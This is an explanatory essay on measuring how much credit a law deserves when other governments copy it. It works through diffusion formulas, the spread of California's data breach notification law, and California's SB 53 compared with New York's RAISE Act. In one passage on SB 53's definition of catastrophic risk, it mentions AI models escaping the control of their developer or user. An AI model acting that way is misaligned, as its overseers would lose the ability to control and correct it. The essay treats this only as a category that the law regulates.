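# Counting the spread of an AI law when valuing the law and the research behind it

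## What a diffusion multiplier measures

Policy diffusion happens when one government's choice changes the chance that another government makes the same choice. Political scientists have studied it among the American states since the 1960s, mostly to learn why one state after another adopts policies such as lotteries or smoking bans. It also matters when valuing a law. If other governments copy the law, some of the effects there may be credited to the original, and for AI laws, how much is credited can change the estimate a great deal.

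A foundation that pays for AI policy research might want to know what California's SB 53 was worth. The law, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general AI models) to disclose how they guard against catastrophic harm. New York's governor signed a similar law that December and Illinois approved one in 2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The foundation would probably get the wrong answer if it counted only the law's value in California, or if it multiplied that value by three because three states have such a law.

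Gilardi (2016), in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, suggested the name "diffusion multiplier" for the idea that whoever influences one jurisdiction directly may reach many more indirectly. Gilardi took it from the "social multiplier" in economics, and thought that maps of which states tend to follow which could help compute it. Computing the multiplier first requires defining it, and the definition depends on how a law spreads.

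### How a law reaches other places

In the simplest case, a law spreads without a second legislature acting, because a firm that must follow one jurisdiction's rule may find it cheaper to follow the rule everywhere. Writers call this the California effect when the rule is Californian and the Brussels effect when it comes from the European Union. Josephson (2024), in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, gives five conditions for it: a large market, the capacity to regulate, a preference for strict standards, targets that can't simply move away, and a product that firms can't easily split into regulated and unregulated versions. The chance of a California effect also depends heavily on how lawmakers write the rule. Josephson put it at about 80% for privacy-law rules on training data, but only about 20% for rules that depend on how much computation went into training a model.

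*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford 2012) sets out the conditions under which EU standards spread abroad without anyone else's agreement. Later writing separates a de facto effect, where companies comply worldwide, from a de jure effect, where other governments copy the rules. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one. A Cato Institute review of Bradford's later book describes American technology firms that had to follow the EU's data protection law globally and then lobbied Congress to use it as a template, so that their domestic rivals would bear the same costs.

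The other routes all run through governments. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to tell four of them apart in the smoking rules that the 675 largest US cities adopted between 1975 and 2000:

- **Learning.** Officials look at whether a policy worked elsewhere. Each extra tenth of a state's population already living under a local smoking rule went with 49% higher odds that another city in the state would adopt one.
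- **Imitation.** Officials copy a government they look up to, whatever the policy does. A city was three times as likely to adopt a rule if its nearest bigger neighbour had one.
- **Competition.** Officials worry about what they will lose to the neighbours, such as restaurant customers who smoke. Cities with many people just outside their limits and under no such rule held back.
- **Coercion.** A higher government pushes, or forbids. A state smoking law cut the odds of a similar local law by 26%, and a state law that preempted local action (that is, overrode it) cut them by 94%.

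Those figures come from estimating each route separately. When Shipan and Volden put all four into one model, the imitation estimate fell by more than half, mainly because it had included the effect of learning. They had data on 675 cities over 25 years. With three states and one year, no statistical method can determine whether New York learned from California or imitated it.

Pressure from a higher level of government doesn't always work as intended, either. Shipan and Volden mention a North Carolina preemption law that left localities three months to pass their own rules. Localities passed 89 in those months, compared with 16 in all the time before. A state law that affects companies nationwide can also provoke calls for federal preemption. The R Street Institute's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor* argues that a batch of California AI bills would in practice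 subject every US technology company to California law, and that Congress should therefore preempt most state regulation of AI.

### The formula

Call the law L. Let S be the set of laws in force, in every jurisdiction and over the whole period that matters, and let V(S) be the reduction in risk that this set secures. Nobody knows in advance which laws will pass, so the formula uses expected values, written E:

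Total effect of L = E[V(S) with L] − E[V(S) without L]

The own effect is the same difference on the assumption that other governments do exactly what they would have done without L. Write S₀ for the laws in force in a world without L, and S₁ for the laws in force in a world with it, including L itself and whatever other governments do in response. Then:

- Total effect = E[V(S₁)] − E[V(S₀)]
- Own effect = E[V(S₀ plus L)] − E[V(S₀)]
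- Diffusion effect = E[V(S₁)] − E[V(S₀ plus L)]
- Diffusion multiplier = total effect ÷ own effect = 1 + (diffusion effect ÷ own effect)

Worldwide compliance by firms counts here as part of the law's own effect, because it happens without any other government responding. An analyst who credits California with changing how a developer behaves everywhere, and then multiplies by the number of states that copied the law, counts much of the same behaviour twice.

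The comparison world also has laws in it. S₀ is the counterfactual, what would have happened without L, and it contains any law that New York would have passed regardless. If that law would have covered the same companies, California's own effect is already smaller than it looks. In the extreme case the own effect is close to zero and the multiplier becomes useless, since dividing by almost nothing can give any number at all. It is better then to report the total effect and leave the ratio out. (How to divide the total among the people who helped to pass L is a separate problem.)

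### Why a count of adopters is not a multiplier

The value of a law's spread depends on whether the other laws would have passed anyway, how much they add to the laws already in force, and how long the difference lasts. Multiplying by three because three states have the law doesn't separate these questions.

Governments that face the same problem at the same time often adopt the same policy, so a run of successive adoptions can come from entirely independent decisions (Braun and Gilardi, 2006). *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares a model in which governments learn only from their own experience with one in which they also learn from one another. The two produce such similar patterns that much of the evidence scholars had accepted for diffusion could have arisen without it. Even specialists often don't measure one government's influence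 on another. *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy* (Matthews and Boehmke, 2026) reviewed 79 articles on the adoption and spread of policies in a leading journal on state politics, and 30 had no such measure.

Data on hundreds of policies don't settle it either. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, followed 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020 to see which earlier adopters best predict the next one. On a common scale, adoption by states under the same party's control scored 0.64 in the 2010s, adoption by nearby states 0.42, and adoption by states with similar populations and economies 0.20. They also simulated the spread of a hypothetical law that starts in California. With the patterns of the 1990s, it spreads through the West and on to states such as Florida. With those of the 2010s, it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast,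 and Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it.

So New York was fairly likely to end up with a law like California's, but that doesn't mean California caused it. DellaVigna and Kim don't interpret their estimates as causal, since a common shock or a shared lobbyist would produce the same pattern. They also found that when one party takes full control of a state's government, the state becomes more likely to pass laws that party favours, which is an influence from inside the state. The dates complicate a simple causal account too, because New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53.

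Even if California did cause the New York law, the New York law may add little, because it regulates the same handful of frontier developers. A second city that bans smoking in restaurants, by contrast, protects a new set of diners. The overlap is the part of a later law's effect that an earlier law on the same firms already secures, and it looks large for these laws. CSIS found four duties that recur across the state and international rules it compared: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. A company that already does this for California has less left to do for New York. Illinois also requires outside audits, so the overlap there is smaller. A count of adoptions can't measure overlap. DellaVigna and Kim's data, for instance, record whether a state adopted a policy but not the text of the law.

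An overlapping law still has some value. It lets a second government enforce the duty, and it keeps the duty in force if the first state repeals its version. An estimate should count these benefits as insurance.

Many laws would have passed eventually, and an earlier law elsewhere only made them pass sooner. If California's law hastened New York's by three years (the bring-forward), California gets credit for three years of whatever New York's law adds, not for its whole life. Repeal and preemption can shorten the benefit further. Repeal can also spread. Matthews and Boehmke cite work showing that states abandon laws that failed elsewhere, especially laws that failed in ideologically similar states.

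Multiplying the three answers together can leave a second adopter adding almost nothing to the multiplier. As an invented example, suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the first law influenced the second state, that any such influence brought the second law forward by three years out of a ten-year period, and that the second law adds a fifth as much per year as the first law's own effect. The second state then adds 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.015 to the multiplier, whereas a count of adopters would add 1. Much higher inputs (an even chance, all ten years, half as much per year) still give only 0.25.

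### How a multiplier falls below one

An earlier law can also make a later one less likely. *Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden, 2006), a study of whether city smoking rules led to state ones, describes two opposite effects. Local laws can snowball, as state politicians see that a policy is popular and workable. Or they can act as a pressure valve, because the people who most wanted a law now have a local one and stop pushing for a state one. Shipan and Volden found the snowball effect where state legislatures were professional and health advocates were strong.

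They also held that the pressure valve works only between levels of government, because one state's law cannot relieve the pressure on another state. That is reasonable for smoking, since a ban in Oregon does not clean the air in an Ohio diner. The assumption is much less safe when different states' laws bind the same companies. If a developer already publishes its safety framework because of California's law, a legislator in another state can fairly say that the public there already benefits. The assumption may be too strong even for tobacco, because Pacheco (2017), in *Free-Riders or Competitive Races?*, found evidence that states free-ride on one another's policies.

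A two-state example shows the effect on the multiplier. State A passes a law that makes developers publish safety frameworks. State B is considering a stronger bill that would impose the same duties on the same developers and also require outside audits. If A's law alone is worth 10 units of risk reduction and B's alone is worth 16, the two together are also worth 16, because B's law contains everything in A's.

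Without A's law, B has a 50% chance of passing its bill, so the expected value is 8. If A acts and B's chance stays at 50%, the expected value is half of 16 plus half of 10, or 13, so A's own effect is 5. Any other effect of A's law depends on how it changes B's chance of passing its bill.

| B's chance of passing its bill once A has acted | Expected value with A's law | Total effect of A's law | Multiplier |
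|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.0 | 8.0 | 1.60 |
| 80% | 14.8 | 6.8 | 1.36 |
| 50% (no reaction) | 13.0 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 11.2 | 3.2 | 0.64 |

In the bottom row, B's legislators look at A's law, decide that the problem is already being handled, and mostly drop the audits. A's law still does some good, but less than its own effect suggests. In the top row, A's law makes B's certain, which is the most influence one state can have on another. The multiplier there is 1.6, whereas counting the adopting states would give 2.

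The multiplier can also be negative. Suppose B had an 80% chance of passing its bill without A's law, which makes the expected value 12.8. A's own effect is then only 2. If A's law cuts B's chance to 20%, the expected value drops to 11.2, so the total effect is −1.6 and the multiplier is −0.8. A's law does no harm in itself, but everyone would have been safer if A had waited for B.

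## Data breach notification: a California technology law that reached every state

State AI laws are too recent for anyone to know how far they will spread. Data breach notification laws are older. They began in California, and every state now has one. That makes them among the best precedents a supporter of California's AI laws could cite, but California deserves far less credit for their spread than a count of the 49 later adopters suggests.

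### From one state to fifty

SB 1386 requires businesses and government agencies to tell California residents when someone has probably stolen their personal information. The bill met almost no resistance. According to Plural Policy's *SB 1386* (2002), the state Senate received it in February 2002, the Assembly passed it 78 to 0, the Senate agreed to the final text 39 to 0, and the governor approved it on 25 September. It took effect in July 2003. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2019) describes it as the first such law in the nation.

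The California law passed partly by luck. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, quote Joe Simitian, a legislator who worked on the bill, crediting "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures" and several other accidents. A law that passed this way could easily have failed, so a reasonable counterfactual is a world in which no state had a notification law in 2003.

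No other state followed for the next year and a half. In October 2004, ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that collected and sold personal data, noticed signs of fraud in accounts that criminals had opened by posing as small businesses. Insurance Journal (2005) reported the company's statement that an investigator had asked it to wait until January before telling consumers. ChoicePoint then wrote to about 35,000 people, all in California. By mid-February 2005 the breach was national news, and Associated Press' *ChoicePoint Struck by ID Theft Crime Ring* (2005) reported that the company was sending letters to 110,000 more people in other states. ChoicePoint later put the total above 163,000 and paid $15 million in penalties and redress to settle charges by the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency.

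California's law was at least part of the reason the public heard about the ChoicePoint breach. Joanne McNabb, who ran the state's privacy office, says in Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005) that people knew of the breach only because of the law. ACLU's *The ChoicePoint ID Theft Case* calls it "a good bet" that the company would otherwise never have admitted the problem. But both had reasons to praise the law, and police were already investigating, which newspapers might have reported even without the law.

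Legislators reacted within days. A bill modelled on California's appeared in Georgia, ChoicePoint's home state, and 26 states were considering notification bills by April. Romanosky and colleagues list the states by the year their laws took effect, up to the end of 2009, when five still had no law: Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi, New Mexico and South Dakota. The last two to act were South Dakota, on 21 March 2018, and Alabama a week later, according to *50 out of 50*, a note by the law firm McDonald Hopkins. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Alabama Governor Signs Data Breach Notification Law* (2018) also counts Alabama as the fiftieth.

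| Year the law took effect | New states | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1 (California) | 1 |
| 2005 | 8 | 9 |
| 2006 | 19 | 28 |
| 2007 | 8 | 36 |
| 2008 | 6 | 42 |
| 2009 | 3 | 45 |
| 2010 to 2017 | 3 | 48 |
| 2018 | 2 | 50 |

California's neighbours were slower to follow it than several more distant states. The eight states of 2005 included Arkansas, Georgia, North Dakota, Tennessee and Texas, while Nevada's law took effect in 2006, Arizona's in 2007 and Oregon's in 2008. This pattern suggests that state legislatures were responding to the same news more than copying their neighbours, although many of them then copied California's text.

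### Whether the laws reduced identity theft

How far a law spread matters to its value only if the law works. Romanosky and colleagues were the first to measure whether breach notification laws reduced identity theft. They grouped the identity theft complaints that people in each of the 50 states sent to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 into six-month periods, then compared the change in states that had just adopted a law with the change in states that hadn't. They adjusted for lasting differences between states, national trends, and factors such as unemployment and other kinds of fraud.

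In the published version, Romanosky and colleagues put the average reduction at 6.1%. A late working version put it at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%, and valued it at about $87 million a year in stolen money. They describe the figure as the effect on theft caused by data breaches, but the complaints they analysed covered all identity theft. According to the highest survey figure they cite, about 35% of identity theft came from information that businesses held. If the laws affected only that part, breach-related theft must have fallen by about a sixth. That would be a large effect for laws that mostly require letters to be sent, especially as fewer than 10% of the people ChoicePoint notified took up its offer of free credit monitoring.

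There are other reasons for caution. The reduction appeared a year after adoption but not at six or eighteen months. Stricter laws did no better than weak ones. A notification law may also prompt more people to report identity theft, which would hide some of the law's benefit. Romanosky and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting how often local newspapers used the phrase "identity theft".

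The most serious limit for estimating a multiplier is that the method misses any benefits California's law brought to people in other states through firms that changed their practices nationwide. If SB 1386 made a national retailer guard everyone's data better, theft would have fallen in all the states at once, and the analysis would have treated the fall as part of the national trend. The estimate therefore covers only what a state gains from having its own law.

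Romanosky and colleagues looked for overlap between the effects of state laws. If a few states' laws were enough to change firms' behaviour everywhere, later laws should have had less effect than earlier ones. They found no significant sign of this. The result is weak evidence against overlap, but it is plausible because many breaches happen at hospitals, community colleges and state agencies and expose residents of only one state. California's law doesn't help the patients of an Ohio hospital, for example. The overlap among frontier AI laws is probably much larger.

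Later researchers disagree about whether the laws work, and *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question "far from settled". *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2022) found that requiring firms to notify consumers had only a small effect, but that requiring them to notify state regulators as well cut identity theft reports by about 10%. Laws that required notice of even low-risk breaches raised identity theft reports by 4%. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, which examined firms rather than consumers, found significantly fewer breaches once the laws were in force.

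Kesari's results also bear on the content of the laws that spread. California was among the states that required notice whether or not a breach was likely to harm anyone. States that copied this low threshold may have copied a flaw. Alabama, the last state to pass a law, added a duty to keep data reasonably secure. An estimate based only on how quickly states adopted a law will miss that a late law can be better than an early copy.

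### Why 49 later laws make 98 state-years

Crediting California with 49 permanent laws requires the implausible assumption that no other state would ever have passed one without SB 1386. Companies everywhere were building large databases, and criminals everywhere were stealing from them. In March 2005, a few weeks after the ChoicePoint news, thieves got into data held by LexisNexis. These breaches affected every state, and some legislatures would have responded even without California's example.

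States could also respond quickly. In those for which Romanosky and colleagues could find the dates, the median bill took four months from filing to the governor's signature. How much sooner California's law led other states to act therefore depends mostly on how much longer the country would have waited for a scandal of this size if no law had forced a company to send letters. It could be months if the LexisNexis breach would have come out anyway, or many years if companies would have gone on hiding their breaches. Two years is a guess between those extremes.

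With that guess, the sum is short:

49 states × 2 years = 98 state-years

Treating the laws as permanent and counting them over twenty years would give 980 state-years, ten times as many. The $87 million a year is for the whole country, and the 49 other states hold about 88% of the population, so two extra years of their laws are worth 0.88 × 2 × $87 million, or about $153 million. Twenty years would be worth $1.5 billion. All the doubts about the original estimate apply to both figures. They count only theft that people reported to the FTC, which was a small fraction of the total, and they don't subtract what the notices cost firms.

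California's influence on firms further complicates the count. ChoicePoint wrote to 110,000 people in states that did not require it to, and accounts of its reasons differ. The company said investigators had found victims across the country, and in the Los Angeles Times' *Treating Personal Data Too Casually* its marketing director distinguished people whose data the thieves might have seen from people whose data they had seen. Pew Charitable Trusts' 2005 report credits pressure from the attorneys general of 19 states. Whatever its motive, ChoicePoint used the California law as a guide for the national mailing, according to Claims Journal (2007). The ACLU noted that the company counted only records that thieves had accessed since 1 July 2003, the day that law took effect. A retail chain quoted in Computerwoche's *Three more US states add laws on data breaches* also used the law, SB 1386, as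 the "baseline" for its response to any breach.

This kind of voluntary notice counts as part of the California law's own effect, and it leaves less for the later laws to add. A rough model gives a sense of how much this matters. Its unit is one year of notification for the whole US population, of which California has about 12%. The other states acted on average a little over four years after California, which the model rounds to four. It assumes that without SB 1386 every state, including California, would have acted two years later than that, in year six.

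California's residents then gain six years, which is 0.12 × 6 = 0.72. Everyone else gains two years, which is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. Suppose instead that California's law had already led firms to give people in other states 30% of the benefit before those states acted.

| | No voluntary notice in other states | 30% voluntary notice in other states |
|---|---|---|
| Own effect of SB 1386 | 0.72 | 2.30 |
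| Diffusion effect | 1.76 | 1.23 |
| Total effect | 2.48 | 3.54 |
| Multiplier | 3.4 | 1.5 |

With voluntary notice, the law does more good in total, but the multiplier falls by more than half. A multiplier can be high just because the law did little by itself. Multiplying the own effect in the second column by the 3.4 from the first gives 7.8, more than twice the right answer.

### How breach notification compares with 602 other policies

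Breach notification is also a biased example, because people cite it knowing that it spread. To predict what will happen to a new law, a forecaster needs data on the whole range of laws, including those that stalled. DellaVigna and Kim have the best data on this. Of their 602 policies, 549 come from a database that political scientists assembled from older collections, and 53 come from economics papers on the effects of state laws. For each policy, they have the year each of the 48 contiguous states adopted it, if it ever did, but they don't have repeals.

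DellaVigna and Kim could follow 46 policies that began in the 2000s or 2010s for at least ten years. By the tenth year, 15 of these had reached ten states or fewer, 17 had reached 11 to 20, seven had reached 21 to 30, and seven had passed 30. Breach notification passed 30 in its fifth year. Laws do spread faster than they used to. More than half of the policies from the 1980s and 1990s had ten adopters or fewer after ten years, compared with a third of the recent ones. But the increase is entirely in laws that reach 11 to 20 states. The share that passes 20 has not grown, and DellaVigna and Kim think getting that far usually takes support from both parties. Even these numbers probably overstate how far a new bill will spread, since a law that no other state copied is less likely to end up in a database or an economics paper.

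DellaVigna and Kim use a hazard model to find out which states follow which. For every state that doesn't yet have a policy, the model estimates the chance that the state will adopt it this year, given which states already have. To measure the influence of geography, they score whether more of the 15 nearest states have adopted the policy than chance would predict, on a scale from −1 to +1. If 16 states have the policy and five of them are among the nearest 15, which is about what chance would predict, the score is close to 0. If ten of them are, the score is close to +1. DellaVigna and Kim score similarity in population and economy, in presidential voting and in party control of the state government in the same way, so the coefficients are comparable.

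| Earlier adoption by states that are... | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearby | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| similar in population and economy | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| similar in presidential vote | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| under the same party's control | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Geographic nearness was the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy in the 1970s, but party control has since replaced it. In the 2010s a state without a given policy had about a 5% chance of adopting it in any one year. Moving the party score from 0 to +1 raises this to about 9%, and moving the geography score by the same amount raises it to about 7%. Even at these higher rates, most states without the policy do not adopt it in a given year. The party effect applies only where one party holds the governorship and both chambers. When a state has a divided government, adoption by other divided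 states does not predict whether it will adopt the policy.

*Who Are Your Neighbors?* (Mallinson 2021) finds that, across 556 policies adopted from 1960 to 2014, the influence of bordering states declined while that of ideologically similar states stayed fairly stable. DellaVigna and Kim, who count the nearest third of states rather than only those that share a border, find no such decline. Both studies find that politics now predicts policy adoption better than geography does.

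Neither result shows that one state causes another to act. The 27 states whose notification laws took effect in 2005 and 2006 would look like rapid diffusion in any model of this kind, whether they were imitating California or reacting to ChoicePoint.

DellaVigna and Kim tested how much of the pattern similar voters could explain by adding measures of how similar voters' opinions are across states and how many people move between those states. For the 2000s and 2010s, the coefficient on nearby states fell from 0.22 to 0.09, so much of the apparent influence of neighbouring states may come from their voters wanting the same things. The coefficient on party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. That rules out shared public opinion as the main reason for the party pattern, but not a shared lobbyist or an organisation that gives the same model bill to one party's legislators in many states.

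### What shared wording proves

Most breach notification statutes followed California's model, as Bingisser (2008) found in *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting*, and many define a breach in nearly the same words. Coincidence is not a good explanation when two laws use the same sentences, so such similarities can look like the causal evidence that adoption dates can't provide.

*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compares the advice on using AI in schools that 35 states and Puerto Rico had published by August 2026. The documents share a great deal of text, and much of it traces back to TeachAI, a non-profit initiative that publishes a template for such guidance. Of the 36 documents, 28 cite TeachAI. Wyoming used the template word for word, and Utah and West Virginia adapted it. Someone who compared only the Utah and Wyoming documents might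 conclude that one state had copied the other, when both had drawn on the template.

Memon and colleagues also counted 61 citations of one state's work in another state's document. In 53 of them, the document only lists the work as a reference or resource. In the other eight, the citing state acknowledges taking something specific, as when Wisconsin marks material as borrowed from Washington. Publishing early helped a state get cited, but not reliably. California published second, in September 2023, and only four states cite it. States in the same region were no more likely to share sources than states far apart, and the party balance of a state's legislature did not predict which equity and safety topics its guidance covered. School guidance isn't binding and is easy to issue, so the results may well differ for statutes. Still, the party pattern in DellaVigna and Kim's data need not hold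 for every kind of AI policy.

Shared wording is good evidence that two texts have a common source, but finding out whether one state copied the other requires checking for an outside template. An acknowledgement or a drafter's testimony is better evidence of the source than any similarity score. Even proven copying shows only where the words came from, because a legislature that has already decided to act will borrow an existing text. Georgia's legislators took California's wording in 2005, but they did so days after a Georgia company had made the national news. By saving drafting time, the borrowing may have brought their law forward by some weeks.

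### A starting assumption for a new state AI law

No study here gives the share of later adoptions that a first law causes, so any starting figure combines data on the number of adopters with a judgement about that share. The median policy among DellaVigna and Kim's recent ones had between 11 and 20 adopters after ten years. Their collection favours laws that spread, so 12, near the low end of that range, is a fair guess. Most of the 12 will probably be states controlled by the same party.

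The other inputs are judgements. The estimate assumes a one-in-four chance that the first law influenced a given adopter, to allow for common shocks and shared templates. It also assumes that this influence brought adoption forward by two years, which is the guess from breach notification. When laws cover the same few developers, each later law might add a fifth as much per year as the first law's own effect. The result is 12 × 0.25 × 2 × 0.2 = 1.2 years' worth of the first law's own effect, or a multiplier of 1.12 over ten years.

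With much more favourable inputs (20 adopters, a 50% chance of influence, three years, half as much value), the multiplier is 2.5. This is too high, because the twentieth law on the same companies can't add as much as the second. Neither figure subtracts anything for states that the first law discourages from passing their own. An analyst who has only a list of adopting states should therefore start a little above 1 and go above 2 only with specific evidence.

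The ChoicePoint case suggests what such evidence might look like. Unlike most laws, a disclosure law can reveal the event that makes other legislatures act. If a disclosure that California required of an AI developer set off a scandal as large as ChoicePoint's, and legislators in other states introduced bills within days, a larger bring-forward would be reasonable.

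## California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law

New York and Illinois both enacted laws like California's SB 53 within ten months of it, whereas no other state followed California's breach notification law for more than two years. The dates alone could overstate SB 53's influence, because New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill before SB 53 reached its final form, and the governor used California's text to weaken that bill. Illinois copied much of the same text and added outside audits, which California doesn't require.

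### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 defines two tiers of developer, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

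The main duty falls on the large developers, each of which must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten matters, such as how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. It deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only models that give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of their developer or user.

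Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, including details such as its intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. Any frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger, and large developers must give those staff an anonymous way to do so.

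SB 53 lets each company choose its own risk thresholds and doesn't set a level of safety that a model has to reach. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework, misleads the public about it or fails to report an incident. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, one maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

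SB 53's own effect is also smaller than its list of duties suggests, because companies were already doing some of what it requires. The legislature found that the major developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough. SB 53 mainly added enforcement, since a company that breaks a published promise now risks a fine. Its incident reporting and staff protections go further than the voluntary frameworks did.

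### How New York came to rewrite its bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is the obvious candidate for a law that California caused, because its final text follows SB 53 closely, but the New York bill first passed before SB 53 had its final text. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) dates the New York bill's passage to June 2025, and the California Legislature's official bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), dates SB 53's final text to September. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the later New York dates.

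| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 January 2025 | A California senator introduces SB 53 |
| 5 March 2025 | New York Assembly members introduce RAISE |
| 12 June 2025 | Both houses in New York have passed RAISE |
| 5 September 2025 | The California Assembly amends SB 53 into its final form |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| 19 December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE on condition that the legislature amend it |
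| 6 January 2026 | New York legislators introduce the amendments |
| 11 March 2026 | The second chamber passes them |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs them |
| 1 January 2027 | The amended RAISE Act takes effect |

The bill New York passed in June 2025 was stronger than SB 53 in most respects. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) forbids large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Fines go up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill covers companies that have spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. It also covers some smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model.

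New York's governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, called chapter amendments. Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that her opening proposal copied SB 53 nearly verbatim. The bill's sponsors, Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, won back some of what she wanted to remove.

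The rewrite removed the ban on unsafe releases and the coverage of imitation models, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It also replaced the computing-cost threshold with California's $500 million revenue threshold, which leaves out companies that have raised billions from investors but sell little. The June bill required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a long account of the final law, doesn't mention that duty.

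New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which starts when a developer has good reason to believe one has happened. Its law still exempts university research and covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

Much of what the rewrite added came from California: the ten-part safety framework, the report with each new model, the summaries on internal use and the lower threshold of 50 people. The required frameworks and model reports are identical in the two states, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York also added its own requirements that large developers file ownership statements and pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can write further rules, including new reporting duties, so the law could become stronger without another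 vote in the legislature. California's agency has no such general power.

An earlier draft of the RAISE Act from the New York State Senate included outside audits and whistleblower protection, but legislators dropped both before the vote in June 2025, when SB 53 was not yet law. Their loss is therefore harder to attribute to California, although Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists both among the things the rewrite removed. MultiState reports that Bores said existing labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower section did.

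### New York without SB 53

Whether California's influence on New York was good or bad depends on what Hochul would have done without SB 53. She might have signed something close to the June bill, giving New York a ban on unsafe releases and fines ten times as high as those it enacted. If so, SB 53 made everyone less safe in that respect. Bores said that some in the industry had presented SB 53 as the ceiling for AI safety rules, which is how one would expect opponents of a stronger law to use an earlier, weaker one.

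Without SB 53, Governor Hochul might instead have vetoed the RAISE Act. The bill had been waiting for six months, and its sponsors complained in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that technology firms had spent millions on lobbying. SB 53 gave Hochul a text that another large state had already enacted and that industry could accept. Tech:NYC (2025), an association of New York technology companies, welcomed the match with California because it reduced the number of different rules.

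An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose SB 53 alone is worth 10 units of risk reduction, and SB 53 together with New York's final law is worth 12. The June bill would have been worth 15 alone, because of the ban, and 16 together with SB 53. Without SB 53, New York would have enacted either the June bill or nothing.

| Chance that New York would have enacted the June bill without SB 53 | Own effect of SB 53 | Diffusion effect | Total effect | Multiplier |
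|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.00 | 2.00 | 12.00 | 1.20 |
| 25% | 7.75 | 0.50 | 8.25 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 5.50 | −1.00 | 4.50 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 3.25 | −2.50 | 0.75 | 0.23 |

The diffusion effect turns negative once the chance exceeds one in three. The law's own effect also shrinks, because a New York law would have bound the same companies anyway.

The result also depends on what the ban was worth. Hochul wrote that the June bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". If courts and regulators could never have agreed on what an unreasonable risk was, the bill might have achieved no more than SB 53 does. If the bill is worth 10 alone and 12 alongside SB 53, the diffusion effect is not negative, whatever Hochul would have done.

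Without California's law, Hochul would probably still have demanded changes to the June bill and settled on a compromise, rather than signing it unchanged or vetoing it. She objected that the bill lacked detail, not that it differed from California's. A one-in-four chance of the June bill becoming law unchanged seems fair, which makes California's influence slightly positive. It would be easy to argue for one in two, which would make the influence negative.

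New York may also have influenced California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 mirrors the measure New York's legislature had already approved. California legislators introduced their bill first, but settled its final text three months after the New York vote. They also drew on a state-commissioned expert report. If New York's vote helped SB 53 pass, New York should get some of the credit for it.

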